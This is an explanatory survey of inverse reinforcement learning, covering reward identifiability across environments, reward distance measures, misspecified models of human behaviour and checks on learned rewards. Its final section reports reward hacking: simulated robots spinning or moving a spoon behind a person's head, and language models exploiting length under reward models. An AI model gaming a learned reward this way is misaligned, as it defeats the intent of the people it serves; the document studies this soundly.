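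Rawat and Rust consider state-only rewards rare in economics, where most choices have a price. Such rewards are more plausible for a robot that only has to reach a certain position, if the effort of moving doesn't matter.

### Several environments

The learner can avoid assumptions about the reward if it sees the same demonstrator in more than one environment. Suppose it records trips both before and after the swap. Before, 73 of 100 trips go left, which implies

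(reward for left − reward for right) + (reward from L − reward from R) = 0.99.

Afterwards, going right is better by 3, so about 95 of 100 trips go right:

(reward for right − reward for left) + (reward from L − reward from R) = 2.94.

Adding the equations and halving gives a difference of 1.97 between the corridors. Subtracting the first from the second and halving gives a difference of 0.97 between the doors. The true differences are 2 and 1, and estimating either one requires both sets of records.

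Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems that run forever. Data from two softmax demonstrators with the same reward, in environments with different transitions or discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the environments are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The environments are different enough if no potential in the first changes the reward in exactly the same way as a potential in the second, except when both potentials are constant. If other such potentials existed, the original and changed rewards would both fit all the data.

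Even when the condition holds, the estimates are poor if the environments are similar. Suppose that instead of swapping the corridors, the builder makes the floor slippery, so that each door leads to the wrong corridor one time in ten. Going left then returns 1.8 on average and going right returns 1.2. The gap falls from 1 to 0.6, and dividing the fall of 0.4 by 0.2 gives the correct difference of 2 between the corridors. But dividing by 0.2 also makes the sampling errors five times as large. With 100 trips in each environment, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5, compared with 0.26 for the swap. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms.

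Observing people with different discount factors works because an impatient person's choices depend more on immediate rewards. Somebody with γ = 0 considers only the rewards at the doors, and goes right 73% of the time. The learner can infer that the reward at the right-hand door is 1 higher, and then use a patient person's trips to work out the difference between the corridors. This requires that the two people want the same things and differ only in patience, and that the learner knows how patient each one is.

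A deadline can have a similar effect. If the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth, choices on the last step reveal immediate rewards, while earlier choices also reflect the future. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator could be in any state after some fixed number of steps, and if the time spent in each state varies enough between different sequences of actions. In a deterministic problem, it is enough that the demonstrator can stay put at the start and eventually reach every state. The two-corridor problem doesn't qualify, because the demonstrator never returns to J.

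Perfect demonstrators are harder to learn from, but observing them in several environments also helps. Cao and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh that suitably chosen environments determine a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 result by Rolland and colleagues that transfer is guaranteed if the environments' transition tables are linearly independent, even when the reward remains partly ambiguous.

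### Choosing the environments

Demonstrations take an expert's time, so the environments are worth choosing carefully. Villin and colleagues start with a fixed list of environments and a reward that is linear in known features. Their method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate, then always selects the environment where a demonstration would add the most information relative to what the learner already has. Information here means how strongly the demonstrator's policy would respond to a small change in the reward weights. A change that amounts to shaping leaves the policy the same, so more demonstrations in the same environment never help detect it.

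The worst regret across the list provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations after a long enough first phase. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. The bound for an environment that isn't on the list has a second term for the parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, so the choice of list matters as much as the method.

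In one experiment, each list had ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The numbers below are the worst regret (with the entropy bonus included), multiplied by 100:

| Method | Environments all equally different | Some similar, some isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
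| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when some environments differed more than others. When they all differed equally, taking them in turn was nearly as good. The first phase, which is needed for the proof, made the results slightly worse.

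The last two rows show that a reward inferred in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy. With several environments, inferring a reward was much better than copying a policy.

A second experiment used 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. With 20 demonstrations, active choice without the first phase did as well as taking turns did with 100. It often selected mazes where walls blocked every goal. Demonstrations there are useful because an expert who wanders at random reveals that all the squares within reach are equally good. The experts in both experiments were simulated, though, and a person shown an unsolvable maze might stop instead of wandering. The learner was also given the experts' β, and the problems were small enough to solve exactly.

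### Averaging the rewards that remain

If there is only one environment and no trustworthy assumption, the learner still has to choose a reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* sorts existing methods into three groups. Most take whichever feasible reward they happen to find. Some seek the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the feasible set, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. Others minimise the average regret, which is equivalent to planning with the average feasible reward, or centroid, as in Bayesian IRL.

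The feasible set has no bounds, so an average exists only after somebody cuts the set down. The usual cut keeps rewards between −1 and 1. The paper proves that this can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. It limits the size of the values and advantages instead, which gives every policy that the demonstrator might follow equal weight. The centroids then have simple formulas, up to scale and a constant:

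| Demonstrator | Centroid |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 for demonstrated actions, 0 for other actions in the visited states |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a \| s) |
| Softmax choice on the ordinary Q | log π(a \| s) − log of the highest action probability in s |

These are easy to estimate from a fixed dataset. In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also the best policy for the true reward.

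After the swap, however, the centroid does no better than the shaped reward, because the third formula gives 0 for left, −1 for right and 0 in each corridor, which is the shaped reward in the table at the start. The agent goes left and loses 3. The paper's simulations show the same tendency. In one, the expert walks right across a grid for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, the arrow actions are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left, but the agent still mostly tries to repeat the expert's actions. That would be correct if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but most people who walk right are trying to reach a place.

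*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also picks one reward from the feasible set, using a least-squares criterion weighted by how often the expert visits each state. Such rules make the answer unique, which makes statistical analysis easier, but they don't make it any more likely to be the demonstrator's reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

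Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one requires a distance that ignores differences that don't change how policies are ranked. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's doesn't work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward and 100 times that reward rank all policies in the same order, even though their values are far apart. A tiny reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, though their values are close.

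The paper proves that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and what it calls S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution applies to rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. It moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average reward for the action.

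STARC distances remove these differences before comparing. One version has three steps:

1. Choose a fixed policy, such as picking every action equally often, and compute its values V under the reward. Replace the reward of each step by its average over next states of r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s). Shaping and S′-redistribution make no difference to the result.
2. Divide by the size of the result, such as the square root of the sum of its squares, unless it is zero.
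3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards.

In the original two-corridor problem, the true reward gives V(L) = 2, V(R) = 0 and V(J) = 1.5. Step 1 turns it into 0.5 for left, −0.5 for right and 0 in the corridors. The shaped reward becomes the same four numbers, so the distance is 0. After the swap, the true reward becomes −1.5 for left and 1.5 for right, while the shaped reward still gives 0.5 and −0.5. Dividing each by its size makes them exact opposites, at a distance of 2, the largest possible. Changing the environment thus moves the same two rewards from the smallest possible distance to the largest, so a STARC distance means little unless the environment is specified.

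EPIC, an earlier distance from 2020, also removes the effects of shaping and scale. It averages over a fixed distribution of states and actions instead of using the transition function, then measures how well the two results correlate. It can therefore be used when the transition function is unknown. But it doesn't remove the effects of S′-redistribution, so the distance may be large between rewards that differ only on steps that can never happen.

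### Changed transitions and changed discounting

S′-redistribution also limits what can transfer to new transitions. Suppose going left on the slippery floor leads to L 90% of the time and to R 10% of the time, and we add a penalty of 1 for reaching L this way and a bonus of 9 for slipping into R. The addition averages −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so demonstrators behave as before. If the floor gets slippery enough that they slip half the time, the same addition averages −0.5 + 4.5 = 4.

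The same problem arises whenever an action's next-state probabilities change. We can then add to the reward a term that depends on the next state and averages zero under the old probabilities but any number we choose under the new ones. A learner that allows rewards to depend on the next state therefore has no guarantee for that action, even with unlimited demonstrations from the old environment.

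Shaping would still work after the swap if the learner used the potential of the state the agent actually enters next. Going left into R would then get a reward of 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, and going right into L would get 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the agent would correctly go right. But nobody in the old building ever went left into R, so the old records contain no evidence about the reward for that step, and the learner could just as well have given it 0.

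A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem, even if the transitions stay the same. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by shaping with discount factor γ₁, and the new agent uses γ₂. Adding up the potentials along a trajectory, most of them no longer cancel. What remains, apart from a constant for the starting state, is an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s′)

for each state s′ that the agent enters. The potential can be any function, so this extra reward can push the agent towards any state, and it is harmless for every potential only if actions have no influence on where the agent goes next.

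With the potentials 2, 2 and 0, an agent with γ = 0.4 gets an unwarranted 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for entering L. The true returns are now 0.8 for going left and 1 for going right, so the agent should go right, but it goes left even though the corridors have not changed.

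## What happens when people do not behave as the method assumes?

In the two-corridor problem, the demonstrator goes left on 73% of trips. Suppose a learner assumes that the rationality parameter β is 2 when it is 1. The share of left trips determines only the product of β and the return gap, so the learner infers a gap of 0.5 instead of 1. The scale is wrong, but the learner still infers a higher return for left. An agent trained on this reward goes left every time and collects a return of 2 per trip.

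A demonstrator who looks only at the first payment, which is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, goes right 73% of the time when β = 1. A learner that assumes the demonstrator has foresight infers that the right trip returns 1 more than the left, when it actually returns 1 less. An agent trained on this inferred reward goes right every time and collects 1 per trip. Copying the demonstrator would have averaged 1.27 per trip, and tossing a coin, which uses no data, would have averaged 1.5.

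### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are of the first kind. Let f be the assumed behavioural model, which turns each reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the person really behaves. A person with the true reward R* produces the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, the learner returns some reward R′ for which

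f(R′) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the strict one, the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order. Under the loose one, they only need to have the same best policies. (The definition also requires that f works when it is correct, and that f could have produced every policy that g produces.)

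A short lemma does most of the work. If f works when it is correct, it is robust to a different model g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some change to the reward that preserves equivalence. In other words, the real person must behave as the model would with an equivalent reward.

For softmax choice under the strict standard, the reward can change only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The first two do not change the softmax policy, and the third has the same effect as changing β. Under this standard, the softmax model can therefore tolerate only a wrong β. The same argument applies to maximum causal entropy, where the weight on the entropy bonus corresponds to 1/β.

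| Assumed model | Ranking of all policies is right if the person | Best policies are right if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice on Q | Follows the same model with any β | Takes the best action most often in every state, and every other action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Follows the same model with any weight on entropy | Behaves as the model would with some reward that has the same best policies |
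| Optimal choice | No guarantee, even for a perfect person | Is perfect |

The optimality model does not allow for departures from optimal behaviour because it predicts only which actions are best. Its prediction changes only when the best policies change, so under the model, a person who behaves differently must have different best policies.

The softmax model can meet the loose standard even when people don't choose as it assumes. Suppose a person takes the best door 60% of the time, however large the difference in returns. This isn't softmax choice, but in the two-corridor problem the learner infers a gap of 0.41 in favour of going left, and the agent goes left. The rest of the ranking may still be wrong. If the junction had three doors with returns of 2, 1 and 0, and the person took them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, the learner would rank the worst door above the middle one, and the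 agent would take the worst door if the best were blocked.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by the same two researchers, suggests it is not just luck that the two softmax models can tolerate a wrong β. Suppose a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward but do not depend on its scale. Halving the reward repeatedly then leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Since the halved rewards approach zero, for every reward the model must predict the behaviour of a person who wants nothing. Any useful smooth model must therefore depend on scale, and an error in how strongly it does so tends to affect only the scale of the learned reward. Similarly, Villin and colleagues show that their transfer guarantees still hold when β is wrong, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

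### Slightly wrong discount factors and transitions

None of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, even under the loose standard. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to similar policies, but left the question open. The longer paper shows that this is not guaranteed. The worst-case error, measured by a STARC distance with a maximum of 1, is at least 0.5 however small the mistake in the discount factor or transition function. Two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common. The discount result holds in any environment where actions affect where the agent goes.

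The two-corridor problem shows where such a large error comes from. Suppose the demonstrator has γ = 1 but the learner assumes 0.9. The 73–27 split then tells the learner that

(reward for left − reward for right) + 0.9 × (reward from L − reward from R) = 1.

Differences of 19 at the doors and −20 in the corridors satisfy this equation. With the correct γ of 1, these differences make the trip to the right better by 1, so an agent trained on them goes right.

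These rewards are very strange, and they have to be even stranger when the assumed γ is closer to the true value. With an assumed γ of 0.99, the differences must be 199 and −200 to cause the same error. If the learner keeps all four rewards between −2 and 2, an assumed γ of 0.9 gives a gap of between 0.67 and 1.4, and the order is always right. A learner that already knew the rewards at the doors would estimate the difference between the corridors as 2.2 instead of 2.

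So the large errors come from the part of the reward that the demonstrations do not determine, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives these theorems from its results on transfer. Assumptions about the true reward do not help on their own, because for every true reward there is a bad reward that fits the data equally well. The learner must also avoid returning that bad reward. For example, if the learner can only return rewards that don't depend on the next state, S′-redistribution is no longer possible and the proof for transition functions fails. This restriction is only safe if the true reward also has that form.

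Even then the answer is usually a little off. On the slippery floor where each door leads to the wrong corridor one time in ten, the gap is 0.6 and 65% of trips go left. A learner that knows the payments at the doors but assumes the floor is firm infers a difference of 1.6 between the corridors, but the true difference is 2. Few people would worry about an error of this size, but under the theorem it counts the same as a disastrous one unless the rewards are also limited.

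Another reason for caution about the discount result is that the theorems compare the learned and true rewards under the same discount factor. If the agent plans with the learner's wrong γ in an unchanged environment, much of the error cancels. With γ = 0.9, even the rewards of 19 and −20 favour going left by 1, because the learner fitted them to a person who mostly goes left. The error causes problems when the agent uses another discount factor or the environment changes. A wrong transition function is more of a problem, since an agent that trains in the real environment will encounter the real transitions.

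### Slightly wrong predictions

A behavioural model could also be wrong in some unknown way but always predict nearly the right policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that such an error is harmless exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. It also proves that no smooth behavioural model has this property if STARC measures the distance between rewards.

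The proof uses rewards very close to zero. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0.01 in favour of the left trip means that 50.25% of trips go left, and the opposite gap means that 49.75% do. The behaviour is almost the same, but the two rewards rank the trips in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is as large as possible. The paper acknowledges that people are unlikely to have such rewards and that a learner is unlikely to infer them.

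The paper's appendix shows that requiring every reward function to have a certain size doesn't exclude those that make one trip only slightly better than the other. A reward of 100 in both corridors makes a reward function large without favouring either trip, so the gap can still be 0.01. Requiring a minimum gap between the trips would work here. If the gap must be at least 0.5, the share going left is either above 62% or below 38%, and a small change in behaviour can't turn one case into the other.

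An agent that reverses a gap of 0.01 loses 0.01 per trip. STARC ignores scale by design, so it treats this reversal like any other. The result is more troubling for very noisy people, because a demonstrator with β = 0.01 and a true gap of 1 also goes left 50.25% of the time, and an agent that gets the order wrong then loses 1 per trip.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it too begins with a negative result. When actions are continuous, as with the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny error in the behavioural model can produce a squared error in the reward weights of more than half the largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct such a case by changing how likely the person is to choose the exact angles in the recording, while leaving every other angle almost unchanged. The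 assumed and real models are then nearly identical overall, but the fit depends entirely on the points where they differ. They consider this case contrived, because a driver who likes an angle of 3.127 degrees will presumably also like 3.128.

Their positive result rules out such spikes by assuming that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward weights, with curvature at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises can't become more attractive again as the weight rises further. Then

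average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is between the person's real choices and the model's predictions for the true reward. Take the learner that assumed β = 2 instead of 1, with the return gap as the only weight and limited to between −1 and 1. The curvature is at least 0.197 and the divergence is 0.083, so the squared error can be at most 0.84. It is actually 0.5², or 0.25. As the assumed β approaches the true one, the bound shrinks to zero.

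The two groups' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity behind the results on discounting and transitions. They also measure squared error in the weights, so mistaking a weight of 0.01 for −0.01 counts as a very small error. Their guarantee is useful to someone who has already resolved that ambiguity and has a fairly good model of how people behave.

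The assumption about curvature can fail, even in a simple navigation problem. It also fails for the short-sighted demonstrator, because the payments in the corridors have no effect on what that person does. In experiments with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including a test with demonstrations by real people, small errors in the behavioural model did not lead to large errors in the reward when the assumption was likely to hold. But people's departures from softmax choice are not always small.

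### Biases like those of real people

Psychologists have documented many systematic biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several of them by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to a power n, then rescales them to sum to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescales |
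| Loss aversion | Replaces each reward with a logarithm of its size, and multiplies losses by c |
| Neglect of duration | Counts the best moment of a trajectory instead of the sum |
| Short horizon | Looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Even optimism that seems mild can hide a preference. On the slippery floor, an optimist with ω = 1 believes that the left door leads to corridor L 98.5% of the time and the right door 45% of the time, when the true figures are 90% and 10%. The optimist therefore expects a return of 1.97 from going left and 1.90 from going right, and with β = 1 goes left only 52% of the time. A learner that assumes realistic beliefs infers that this person hardly cares which door to take.

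Chan and colleagues used simulated people because a real person's true reward function isn't available to check the answer against. In small random environments and a driving simulation, they compared a learner given the person's bias with one that modelled the person's choices as softmax. The softmax learner did much worse, and its estimates could be less accurate than its prior. For example, in a grid world with two prizes, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for the smaller, nearer prize because the larger one is out of view. The softmax learner infers that the nearer prize can't be worth much less than the larger one.

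A learner that knows the bias can learn more from a biased person than from a perfect one. In the random environments, this happened for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion, given enough data. The driving task shows why. A driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner must work out which of four reward functions the driver has. The learner's log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the true reward function), which is 1.386 if it gives all four the same probability.

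| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from using the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

(The last two columns come from a second inference method. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the weights, and the return is normalised.) Drivers who look seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever they want, so the learner can infer almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who care a lot about speed leave the road to overtake, which reveals that preference. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly, but this helps only if the learner knows that the demonstrations are short-sighted.

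The learner often doesn't need a perfect model of the bias. When its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better than the softmax learner in many cases. It also did better when its model mixed up two kinds of short-sightedness, a short horizon and steep discounting. However, these simulations included only one bias at a time, and real people probably have several at once.

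### Options the person never considered

A person can also choose sensibly from a different set of options than the learner assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one in its dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging and high prices.

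Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person knew about the best option. They tested each class on four grid worlds containing lava, with six random pairs of option sets per world, and measured regret against a robot that knew the right set. The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did.

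If a person knows the best option, a robot that assumes they had fewer options than they did tends to be overconfident, and one that assumes they had more tends to be underconfident. Swapping the real and assumed sets of options turns one mistake into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely and the person would choose the same thing from either set.

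In the dangerous class, the robot's model of the person's choices includes options the person lacks and omits options the person has, and the best option is among those the person lacks. Its worst cases had about ten times as much regret as the worst cases in the two neighbouring classes. Adding a third door with a return of −10 to the two-corridor problem illustrates this. If the person knows about the right-hand door and the third door but has never noticed the left one, going right is the best option they know of. A learner that models the person as choosing between left and right observes them picking the worse option every time, and infers the opposite of the truth with growing confidence.

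A realistic bias can be enough to mislead the robot. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. The best route avoided the lava by never going to the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot assumed that the person had considered the lava-free route and rejected it. The regret was 0.666, compared with a reward of 2 for reaching the goal in the study's main experiments. The robot was at least less certain than it should have been.

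If the person chooses something outside the robot's assumed set of choices, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. In all the cases above, the person's choice was in that set, so there was no such warning.

### Can the bias be learned too?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that we can't infer both the reward and the behavioural model from the data without further assumptions. If they are right, we can't avoid the damage done by wrong assumptions about people by making none.

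They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any planner p, define an opposite planner that does with R what p would do with −R:

p⁻(R) = p(−R).

Then p⁻(−R) = p(R) = π. A rational person who wants R behaves exactly like an anti-rational person who wants −R and is consistently terrible at getting it. Other pairs fit as well. All four of these produce the 73–27 split:

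| Planner | Reward | Agent trained on this reward | The same agent after the corridors swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β = 1 | 2 for the left trip, 1 for the right | Goes left | Goes right |
| Softmax with β = −1 | −2 for the left trip, −1 for the right | Goes right | Goes left |
| Goes left 73% of the time, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Has no preference | Has no preference |
| Softmax that looks one step ahead | −0.31 for choosing left, −1.31 for right | Goes left | Goes left |

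More data can distinguish some of these cases. After the swap, the person in the first row would go right on about 95% of trips, while those in the last two rows would behave as before. But the first two rows predict the same behaviour in every environment, so observing the person in more environments cannot distinguish them.

The natural response is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that this doesn't pick out the right one:

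1. Anyone who has a program for a pair can run the planner on the reward and get the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The pairs in the last two rows need only a program for the policy and a few more instructions. They are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The opposite of any pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is nearly as simple as the original.
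4. A true account of a person, with all their biases and wishes, probably contains much more than the policy does. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong answers.

The last step is a judgement about people, while the others are mathematical. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises the outcome as a set of impossibility theorems showing that a learner that prefers pairs that are simple overall always has degenerate solutions available.

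"Nearly as simple" allows a fixed difference in length, and even a small one can matter. If the minus signs took 20 bits, a learner that halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit would favour the rational version by about a million to one. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and in some languages the anti-rational planner is the shorter one. The short-sighted planner in the last row is also hard to dismiss, because real people are sometimes short-sighted. The argument rules out only a learner that infers people's wishes from behaviour and simplicity alone, and every method in use assumes more than that. Softmax choice with a positive β, for example, excludes the anti-rational reading from the start.

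### Learning biases from known rewards

Another way to break the tie is to watch people in tasks where the reward is already known, as Shah and colleagues explored in 2019. The learner fits a planner to those tasks, then keeps it fixed while inferring the reward in a new task. In the two-corridor problem, we could pay people the stated amounts and record which way they go. If 73% of trips go left, the anti-rational planner is wrong, because it would go left only 27% of the time. If 73% go right, people are probably looking only at the first payment, and the learner can allow for that in other tasks.

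This works only if people have the same biases in both tasks and the experimenters really know the rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that studying real people this way is circular, because experimenters need assumptions about behaviour to find out what those people want. Paying people helps, but they may also care about finishing early or pleasing the experimenter.

Chan and colleagues report that Shah's method improved very little on assuming softmax choice. Shah and colleagues attribute this to their neural network planning less reliably than an exact calculation. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

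The problem can be more manageable if the learner assumes a particular type of bias and estimates only its details. Hong and colleagues cite work by Reddy and colleagues, who assumed that people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about how a system responds to them. Learning those beliefs made the inferred reward more accurate. Someone still has to choose the right type of bias, although the simulations with short-sighted people suggest that a choice that is close to right may be good enough.

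### Saying only how bad the demonstrator is

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the mistakes at all. For each demonstrator k, somebody declares a number εₖ, the most return that this person's behaviour loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps every reward function r for which

best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ, for every k.

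Each condition is linear once the learner adds values V for the states, as in the linear programme for offline data. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any bound by shrinking the rewards. The example below omits this requirement to keep the familiar numbers.

The usual demonstrator goes left 73% of the time and loses 0.27 per trip on average. Let D be the return of the left trip minus that of the right. If D is positive, the demonstrator loses 0.27 × D, so D can be at most 1. If D is negative, the loss is 0.73 × |D|, so D can't be below −0.37. Other demonstrators narrow this range or leave it alone:

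| Demonstrator | Declared loss | Values of D that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left 73% of the time | 0.27 | −0.37 to 1 |
| Goes left 90% of the time | 0.10 | −0.11 to 1 |
| Goes right 73% of the time | 0.73 | −2.7 to 1 |
| All three | | −0.11 to 1 |

A softmax learner would infer the wrong order from the short-sighted demonstrator in the third row. Here the same trips add no information, but they do no harm. The declared loss also rules out the anti-rational reading, under which D would be −1, because the first demonstrator would then be losing 0.73 per trip instead of 0.27.

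Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and that it strictly shrinks the set if the newcomer spends enough time on new states and actions relative to their declared loss. They measure what remains by the most that a truly optimal demonstrator could lose under any reward still in the set. In the example this is 0.11. One theorem bounds it by

the smallest value of (distance from the optimal demonstrator's behaviour + declared loss),

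taken over all the demonstrators and mixtures of them, where the distance compares how often each state and action occurs. So one good demonstrator is enough, and so is a group whose average behaviour is close to optimal.

A second theorem applies even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound is tight enough to rule it out. In the two-corridor problem, the last wrong values of D remain, because only someone who nearly always goes left can rule them out. In larger problems, there are more ways for people to be bad at different things, and a finite number of suitable demonstrators can be enough.

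Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which the first bound is arbitrarily small but two likelihood-based methods still have a fixed error. One is maximum entropy IRL with a separate β for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. Both combine all the data into a single score, so a large amount of poor behaviour can outweigh a little good behaviour. In experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models, the new method did better than the baselines.

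As with other feasible sets, the learner still needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain. The guarantees also depend on the declared losses being true. If the short-sighted demonstrator's loss were declared as only 0.1, D would have to lie between −0.37 and 0.14, which excludes the true value of 1. Declaring a very large loss is safe but rules out almost no rewards. To choose a useful number, someone must already know roughly how well each demonstrator performed under the true reward. A driving school might know this from examiners' marks, but most recorded behaviour has no such marks.

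## How can a learned reward be checked before it is used?

Developers can rarely confirm that the assumed behavioural model fits the people who supplied the data, but they can test the learned reward. The quickest tests take minutes and use existing data, while the most demanding test involves training an agent on the reward and observing what it does.

### Held-out data

The usual first check is to set aside some comparisons before fitting the reward model, then count how many of them the model ranks as the person did. Noise in people's answers limits the score. In the two-corridor problem, a person with β = 1 chooses the left trip 73% of the time, so even ranking the trips by the true reward matches only 73% of the held-out answers.

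Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap. Learned gaps of 1 and 5 both favour the left trip, so both score 73%, but the likelihood of the held-out answers distinguishes them. The average of −log(probability given to the recorded answer) is 0.58 for a gap of 1 and 1.36 for a gap of 5, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving both answers equal probability. For demonstrations, the equivalent check is the likelihood of trips left out of the fit.

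Neither check can detect a wrong score for an action that never appears in the log. The reward model that overrated "across" ranks every logged trip correctly and gets the best possible likelihood, but an agent using it still goes across every time. More held-out answers from the same log wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this problem in three simulated robot tasks. They fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons, which a computer answered using a known reward function, and tested them on 1,770 comparisons of new trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

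| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The first robot folded its arm and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The reward model had learned to give a little reward for speed because faster movement happened to go with slightly higher reward in the training data. The feeding robot sometimes moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where moving toward the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth, and the model had learned to reward that backward movement.

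The test trajectories came from the same source as the training ones, an expert policy with random actions mixed in, so they contained few or no examples of fast spinning or spoons behind heads. Higher accuracy on held-out data didn't reliably lead to better policies either. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. Strong optimisation pushes the language model towards answers that are rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features such as length can dominate the scores of these answers.

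### Distance from a known reward

A developer can test a reward-learning method on a task whose true reward is known. They run the whole procedure with simulated answers, then measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, using a distance such as STARC or EPIC that ignores shaping and scale. This checks only the method, because a developer who had the true reward for the real task would not need to learn it. They have to hope that the result carries over to real people and the real task.

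Like held-out accuracy, a distance such as EPIC can miss errors on states outside the data used to compute it, because it averages over states and actions that the user chooses. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to compare rewards learned from noisy answers with rewards learned from error-free ones. The rewards from noisy answers were closer to the true reward on the states in the training comparisons, but further from it on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning. The distance on the visited states is the one that matters, but measuring it requires training a policy first.

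### What the model responds to

Another check is to look at which inputs change the predicted reward. A saliency map shows how much the reward at each step would rise or fall if each input changed slightly. For the reaching robot, Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward rose as the vertical gap between hand and target grew, although it should have fallen. It also rose slightly with the speed of the joints.

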